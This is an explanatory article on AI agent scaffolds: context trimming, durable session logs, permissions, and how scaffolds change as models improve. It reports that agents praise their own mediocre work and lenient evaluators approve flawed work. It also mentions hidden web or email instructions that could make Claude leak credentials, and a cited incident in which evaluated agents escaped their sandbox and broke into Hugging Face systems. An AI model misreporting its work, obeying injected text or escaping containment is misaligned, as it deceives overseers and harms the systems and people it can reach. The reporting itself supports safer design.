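The types of failure help explain the gains. With the full history, 34 of the 250 attempts failed because the agent relied on an old copy of the form, for example by adding a room charge that was already there. Keeping only five tool calls reduced these failures to 6 but raised the number of attempts that ended too early from 9 to 18. In one of them, the remaining balance had dropped out of the context, and the agent submitted the form with $195 still to assign. The summary of the last three removed messages reduced early endings to 3.

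The saving of more than 60% is in tokens, and the saving in money may differ. The trimmed agent's history changes on nearly every turn, as in the costly method that Yang and colleagues tested, which limits how much of it can be cached. If the full-history agent had read 90% of its input from a cache at a tenth of the price, its 1.48 million tokens would have cost as much as 281,000 uncached ones. That is about half of what the trimmed agent's tokens would cost without caching, although part of its prompt could be cached too. Lodha and colleagues don't report cached and uncached input separately. Their token counts are probably averages per task, not totals for all 50 tasks as they state, because the 2,600 output tokens they report would hardly be enough to fill in 50 forms.

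Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less from the same changes. Its success rose from 88.0% to 94.5% and its token use fell by 37%, but the 50 tasks took 11.3 hours instead of 6.2. The researchers don't explain the slowdown. Lost caching could be part of the cause, since the model has to reprocess any text that changed.

A model with perfect long-context reliability would always use the newest copy of the form, so trimming should improve its accuracy very little. Trimming might still save money, depending on the price of cached input and the length of the run.

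### Keeping the session outside the loop

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, shows that a scaffold can do more than manage the context window. At first, each agent's loop, history and working files shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble diagnosing unresponsive sessions, because looking inside the container could expose a user's data.

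Anthropic then split the system into three parts:

- The session is a durable log of everything that happened. The scaffold only adds to it and never edits earlier entries.
- The loop writes each event to the log and keeps nothing that it would need after a crash.
- The sandbox, where Claude runs code and edits files, is separate from both, and the loop treats it like any other tool.

Suppose the server running the exam agent's loop crashes at step 120. The service starts a new loop, which fetches the log and continues from the last recorded event. If a sandbox fails instead, the loop reports a tool error to Claude, which can request a new sandbox. The new sandbox starts from a standard setup, so any files stored only in the old one may be lost.

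Recovery is harder if the crash comes between an action and its record. If the agent books a room but crashes before the log records the reply, a new loop can't determine whether the booking went through, and retrying might book a second room. *L3M* (2026), which describes another system built around a log, acknowledges that this gap remains. Closing it requires support from the booking service, such as recognizing a repeated request number and ignoring the duplicate.

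Like GrepMem's log, this one keeps what compaction removes. The loop can fetch any stretch of past events, such as the few before a mistake, and reorganize them before they enter the context.

Anthropic reports that the redesign cut the median wait for an agent's first token by about 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. Agents no longer wait for a container to start unless they need one. Anthropic gives no figures for how often recovery works. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that all the recovery machinery sits in one operator's infrastructure, which can fail.

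### Audit and permissions

Suppose a student asks in March why the agent changed an exam date in January. The context window from that day no longer exists, and compaction may have removed the relevant email even during the run. A log can still contain the email, the tool call that changed the date, and the time of each. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex save such logs by default, with a timestamp for every event and a token count for every model call. Much of this information is useful to an auditor or an accountant but would only take up space in the model's context.

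An auditor also has to trust that nobody changed the record. An agent can rewrite its own memory files, and a model-written summary can omit details. An append-only log outside the sandbox is better evidence, as long as the agent's code can't access it.

A log can't stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't, so the scaffold has to enforce permissions separately. In the original Managed Agents design, Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials for other services. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or an email and get Claude to reveal the credentials. Anthropic now keeps credentials where code in the sandbox can't reach them. For custom tools, Claude calls an intermediary program, which fetches the credential from a secure store and contacts the service.

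If an agent does everything through a command line, the scaffold receives only a string of text for each action. A dedicated email tool has separate fields for the recipient and the message, so the scaffold can check them, record them or ask a person to confirm. Anthropic recommends such checks for actions that are hard to reverse. An editing tool can also block changes to a file that has been modified since the agent last read it. Even a model with perfect recall of its context would miss a change that someone else has just made, because that change isn't in the context.

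### Reports from long-running agents

Context handling can itself cause failures in production. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked its earlier reasons for what it was doing, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

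The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The company documents the bug and its dates, but not how much the quality of the work fell or how much usage increased.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. With compaction alone, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers restarted each agent every hour, telling it five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. They say this helped but give no comparison with agents that weren't restarted, so the evidence is anecdotal. They expect better models to make the restarts unnecessary.

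*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports more detailed records from a single research project, which has used Claude Code since January 2026 and has a codebase of 633,000 lines. Small programs run automatically during the work to save notes and bring them back into the context. Since July, they have run 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. These counts show that the memory software became dependable, but not whether it improved the agent's work. Helwig did not compare the agent's work with and without the software, but has published a test protocol that other teams could use to do so.

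## What happens to scaffolds when models improve

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of removing parts of a scaffold that a better model no longer needed. It comes from experiments in which Claude builds whole applications over several hours.

### One scaffold across three Claude models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, tended to wrap up early near the supposed limit of its context window, a habit called context anxiety. The problem also appeared in Cognition's coding agent Devin, and Cognition fixed it by turning on the million-token window, according to *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael. The article also reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. The cause therefore seems to have been partly this wrong estimate, and not only the usual degradation in long contexts.

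A model upgrade can create scaffold work as well as remove it. Sonnet 4.5 had new behaviors that didn't fit the old scaffold of Cognition's agent, Devin. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) points out that the model summarized its work aggressively near the end of the context window and wrote its observations to files. Cognition rebuilt Devin around the new model, which made Devin twice as fast and 12% better on Cognition's own tests.

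Anthropic handled the early wrap-up with context resets. One agent turned the user's specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left a written handoff for the next fresh agent. When Anthropic ran the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, the early wrap-up was largely gone. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

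The scaffold for Opus 4.5 still divided the work into "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the building agent and a separate evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished feature had to do. One agreement had 27 criteria. After Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the developer removed the sprints too, and the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

| Part of the scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
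|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a full window | Context resets | Compaction | Compaction |
| Division of the work | One feature at a time | One feature at a time | None |
| Detailed specification | From the user | From a planner agent | From a planner agent |
| Separate evaluator | None | After every sprint | After the whole build |

The scaffold for Opus 4.5 dropped the resets but added a planner and an evaluator, so it had more agents than the scaffold for Sonnet 4.5.

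The evidence on resets is stronger than the evidence on sprints. Two companies saw Sonnet 4.5 wrap up work early, and Anthropic tested that model's successor in the same scaffold. Anthropic published no scores comparing runs with and without sprints, and its main examples for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were different applications. The developer first cut many parts at once, couldn't match the earlier results, and then removed one part at a time. That method is sensible, but one person still judged each part by looking at the finished applications.

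### A working game at 20 times the cost

The developer kept the planner and evaluator after moving to Opus 4.6, and an earlier comparison shows why the developer valued them. Opus 4.5 was given a one-sentence request for a program to design and play retro video games. It built the program once as a single agent and once in the full scaffold, where the planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints.

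The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its game didn't work because the characters ignored all input. The scaffold's program had better editing tools and a game that the developer could play, although one level had a wall that the character couldn't get past. The scaffold's run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

The comparison used one request and one run per setup, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results. The single agent also didn't get the scaffold's budget, which was 20 times larger, for more attempts or testing. It shows that the scaffold could produce a working program where a single cheap run failed, but not how much of the difference came from the planner, the evaluator or the extra computation.

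Anthropic added the evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. In early runs, the separate evaluator was lenient too. It found real problems and then approved the work anyway. The developer had to revise its instructions several times, but found this much easier than making the builder critical of itself. The evaluator also operated the running application as a user would, so it could find faults that are hard to see in the code.

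The developer asked Opus 4.6 to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The build took about four hours and cost $124. The better model still left central features unfinished. In the first round of testing, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the second, that the record button didn't record anything. But for simpler parts that Opus 4.6 could build reliably by itself, the developer found that the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

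Without the planner, the builder started work before writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features. Later models may not have this weakness, since nothing prevents a builder from planning first.

### The same compaction with better models

Better models can also get more out of the same scaffolding. Anthropic ran three models with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%.

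Anthropic's explanation is that newer models are better at choosing what to remember. They may also be better at searching. Sonnet belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models than Opus, so the first improvement isn't only due to the model being newer. One could separate these causes by having Opus 4.6 continue from summaries that Sonnet 4.5 wrote, and vice versa.

The scaffold made a large difference even for Opus 4.6. Its score of 84% is 39 points higher than its score with only search and page fetching. That gap is almost as large as the 41 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with compaction. The two Opus 4.6 setups may differ in more than compaction, such as in the number of tokens allowed, but the result suggests that a model this strong still needs help with its context.

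Notes from *Pokémon* games show the change more concretely. Anthropic gave the models a memory folder and compared them after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly copied down what characters told it, and two files contained nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its own mistakes, such as the bag's 20-item limit and the need to defeat one kind of opponent before that opponent can use a sleep attack.

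Good notes partly result from good play, because a model that never leaves the second town has few lessons to write down. But much of what Sonnet 3.5 wrote would have been useless to any player. The folder stayed just as simple, and the improvement came from what the models put in it.

### The bitter lesson

Many developers expect better models to make most scaffold work pointless. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that this helped at first but was later outperformed by general methods that could use more computing power. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, after many researchers had spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game.

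*The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) applies this to agents in its strongest form, claiming that every workflow developers define becomes useless with the next model. For example, Zmiev says that prompts telling models to reason step by step became irrelevant when OpenAI's o1 began reasoning by itself. Zmiev also cites a test by Dan Luu, who gave agents 26 instructions on how to test their code. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and some popular sets of instructions did worse.

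In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a general scaffold built on this idea. Before the model has seen the task, most scaffolds fix the workflow, the time limit for each command and the point at which compaction begins. Freehand leaves these decisions to the model. It provides a command line, a memory that the model edits itself, and a meter. Its prompt is about 200 words long.

Researchers compared Freehand with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own maker's model. Freehand scored higher in all 11 settings, by an average of 5.1 points, and cost 49% less. With weaker models, the makers' scaffolds did better than Freehand. The researchers say fixed rules help weak models but restrict strong ones.

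A small test in *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) shows how a fixed rule can hinder an agent. One scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds, but one task required a build that took 35. Agents passed that task in one of four runs, after spending eight to ten turns trying to get around the limit. When the model could choose its own limit, it passed all four times. On the other seven tasks, agents passed every run in both scaffolds. The smaller model, Haiku 5.5, also did better with fewer rules, so this test didn't reproduce the reversal for weaker models. But the tasks were short, and a longer one might give a weak model more chances to make mistakes.

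### A day of machine learning in one session

The most careful evidence comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which tested agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours for each attempt. It compared elaborate scaffolds, which build trees of candidate solutions or coordinate teams of specialized agents, with a single coding-agent session in which the scaffold only prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The table shows how often each approach would have won a medal.

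| Model | Single session | Best elaborate scaffold tested |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | 22.2% |

Only GLM's difference in medals is too large to be due to chance. The differences are clearer in the average share of human competitors that the entries beat. By that measure, GLM and Kimi K3 both did better in the single session than in any elaborate scaffold tested. Kimi's entries beat 73% of competitors in the single session and 68% in the best elaborate scaffold. Gemma 4, the weakest model, clearly benefited from an elaborate scaffold, beating 43% of competitors with it and 32% in the single session. The results support the claim that strong models don't need elaborate scaffolds, and they suggest that GLM and Kimi perform somewhat worse with them.

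Adding agents didn't help GLM either. On 14 of the competitions, its medal rate was 55.7% in a single session and 52.4% with three independent sessions in parallel. When the parallel agents could send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%.

The single session cost more in tokens because it sent its growing history again at every turn. With GLM, a run cost about $12, compared with $2 for a scaffold that moved work into shorter sessions. That difference mattered little here because renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85. In office work with no processor to rent, a sixfold difference could decide which scaffold to use, whether or not the model needs the scaffold's help.

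Data from the finance-software company Ramp suggest a similar pattern in programming. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the models with the largest and smallest losses when switched from their maker's scaffold to a generic one with only a command line. The index is Artificial Analysis's general measure of model ability.

| Model | Ability index | Maker's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
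|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models lost almost nothing, but both come from Anthropic, so the cause could be how Anthropic trains its models or designs Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same ability index, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, so ability can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's models may depend more on Codex because OpenAI trains them to work in it.

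### What the minimal scaffolds still contain

Freehand and the single session are still scaffolds. Both let the model run commands and keep files, and tell it how much of some resource it has used or has left. In the competitions, the largest improvement came from giving the model a command line and files instead of a chat interface.

Brilliantov and colleagues' agent also evidently needed a way to check the time, but it did worse when the scaffold sent unrequested reminders. The agent had one tool for checking the hardware and the remaining time, and others for running jobs in the background. Removing only the background tools did no harm, but removing the hardware and time tool as well lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%. The rate also fell, to 48.9%, when the scaffold sent reminders of the elapsed time.

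These results suggest that the parts of a scaffold likely to last are those that even a model with perfect judgment would need. Such a model would still need somewhere to store what doesn't fit in its context window, a computer to run programs on, and a clock, but not resets to keep it from stopping early or sprints to keep it organized. Claude also can't hear, so even a flawless evaluator would have needed a tool for analyzing sound to judge the music in Anthropic's music program.

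The bitter lesson applies mainly to the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's poor judgment. Sutton favored search and learning, general methods that improve with more computing power. A command line, or a subagent that the model can start as needed, lets an agent use more computing power without prescribing how to solve the task. Anthropic's experience with tools fits this. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and a text editor, and Claude Code still builds on the same two tools.

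Better models may remove only one of the two reasons for using a separate evaluator. The evaluator compensates for the builder's leniency toward its own work, which training might fix. But it also provides a check from outside the builder's context, which may still be useful because a builder that has misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks itself.

As models improve, agents will still need some way to handle overflow as long as jobs can exceed the context window, but they may not need a fixed rule for when to compact. AdaCoM's managers, for example, kept more raw history for the agents that did better without a manager.

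### Waiting for the next model

A more practical argument for relying on models is that months of work on a scaffold may improve an agent less than waiting six months for a better model. The Claude releases give this some support. Opus 4.5 made the context resets built for Sonnet 4.5 unnecessary about two months after Sonnet 4.5 was released, and Opus 4.6 followed less than three months later. METR's comparison is also consistent with this, since the commercial scaffolds didn't clearly beat METR's own.

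But waiting for better models would not have produced the evaluator, which still found missing features with Opus 4.6, or the compaction Opus 4.6 used to score 84% on BrowseComp. A company that already has customers may reasonably build a fix that lasts only two months, provided it takes little work to build and is easy to remove. Anthropic warns that outdated parts of a scaffold can hold a model back, so developers should recheck their scaffolds with each new model.

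Scaffolds also contribute to the next model. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models absorb their scaffolds into their weights, and engineers then delete the parts the models no longer need. If so, it would be misleading to credit the next model's gains to the model alone. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, who found it hard to tell what had improved agents around the end of 2025 because the scaffold, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed.

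*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this process, which it calls harness distillation. Developers use a specialized scaffold during training, teach the model the behavior it produces, and then discard the scaffold. The paper also reports that the simple approach failed when researchers trained a model on runs from a scaffold with extra tools and then removed those tools. The model kept trying to call them until it ran out of turns, and its score on a chemistry task stayed at 12%. Training can teach a model a habit such as planning before acting, but it can't replace a database that the agent could search only through the scaffold.

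### Tasks that outlast the window

The main counterargument is that some tasks will be too long for any model to handle alone. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) name four limits that a task lasting days or weeks will cross: the context window, the lifetime of the running program, the time between a person's visits, and the time until some component fails. They rely on the scaffold to keep the task going past these limits.

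The researchers' own agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, while a person checked in once a day. A timer repeatedly started a new session of the lead agent, which read its files, decided what to do, handed work to other agents, wrote down the new state and stopped. The lead agent went through 211 sessions and 47 context resets, and referred 25 questions to the person.

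The files also let the agent improve during the job. Once, a worker agent ended its turn while the program it was watching was still running, which left a computer idle. The agent in charge added a rule against this to every worker's instructions. When a worker did it again, the rule was added to the scaffold, which then blocked workers from ending a session while their program was running, and the problem didn't recur.

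This was a single job with no comparison, so it shows that such a scaffold can work for ten days, but not that a simpler one would have failed. Anthropic had dropped resets, but Nijkamp and colleagues used some of theirs to save money, since a fresh session reads a short file instead of a long history. A model with better judgment would still save money this way, though cheaper cached input might reduce the savings.

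A long job doesn't necessarily produce much text. In machine learning, much of a day goes into waiting for training to finish. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran GLM 5.2 on ten competitions with compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of a million-token window. It won medals in 20 of 40 attempts, compared with 23 of 40 with the full window, a difference that could easily be chance. In the runs with the lower limit, the agent compacted its history 9.5 times on average, removing about 50,000 tokens each time. The total over 24 hours was roughly half a million tokens, which would fit in a million-token window.

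At that rate, a job would pass a million tokens on its second or third day. A larger window would take longer to fill, and a model with perfect recall could then do without most compaction. The agent would still need a record outside the running program to recover from a crash. The session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents serves this purpose.

Other developers also keep such records. According to *Dalek* (2026), DeepSeek's scaffold stores each session as an append-only log and derives everything the model sees from it. *Recursa* (2026), a system that improves its own store of instructions and skills, combines a permanent log with a programming session in which the model can search the log and start subagents. These designs show what developers currently find useful, but they don't prove that future models will need the same things.

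### Instructions, permissions and new work

Breunig argues that work around the model will also last because clear and consistent instructions will always be hard to give, however good AI gets. People are intelligent, yet they often fail to explain to each other what they want. Breunig is editing a handbook on context engineering, so he has a stake in the subject's future, but his point is sound, since no model can know that a particular lecturer always moves the biology exam if nobody has written it down.

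This argument has limits, because models can fill many gaps themselves. Anthropic's planner could turn one sentence into a detailed specification that the developer liked, and Luu's agents did well without being told how to test their code. Instructions about how to do a job are therefore likely to lose value as models improve, while facts about what a particular user wants will stay valuable. A scaffold can store those facts and show them to the model once someone has supplied them.

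Permissions may become more important as models improve. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) argues that abilities will move into the model but that permissions, isolation and company policy must stay outside it. It cites a July 2026 incident in which agents in a frontier lab's evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic similarly argues that giving an agent a narrow credential is safe only if the agent can't do much harm with it, and that this assumption gets weaker as models become more capable.

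Better models also make new scaffolds possible. Managed Agents originally gave each agent a single isolated environment because earlier models couldn't manage several. Since the redesign, one agent can work in many. The developer of the application-building scaffold concluded that the range of useful scaffolds "moves" as models improve rather than shrinking.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional customer story, gives a recent example. Silas Alberti of Cognition says that earlier agents stayed on task for at most about an hour, while Claude Fable 5 once worked overnight for eight hours and made real progress. Devin, Cognition's agent, can now watch a company's chat channel or live systems and start work without a request. This requires software to watch for events, start the agent and limit what it may change. McAteer expects the scaffolds that remain to serve mainly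 human attention. The overnight run fits that expectation, since someone has to review eight hours of changes afterward.
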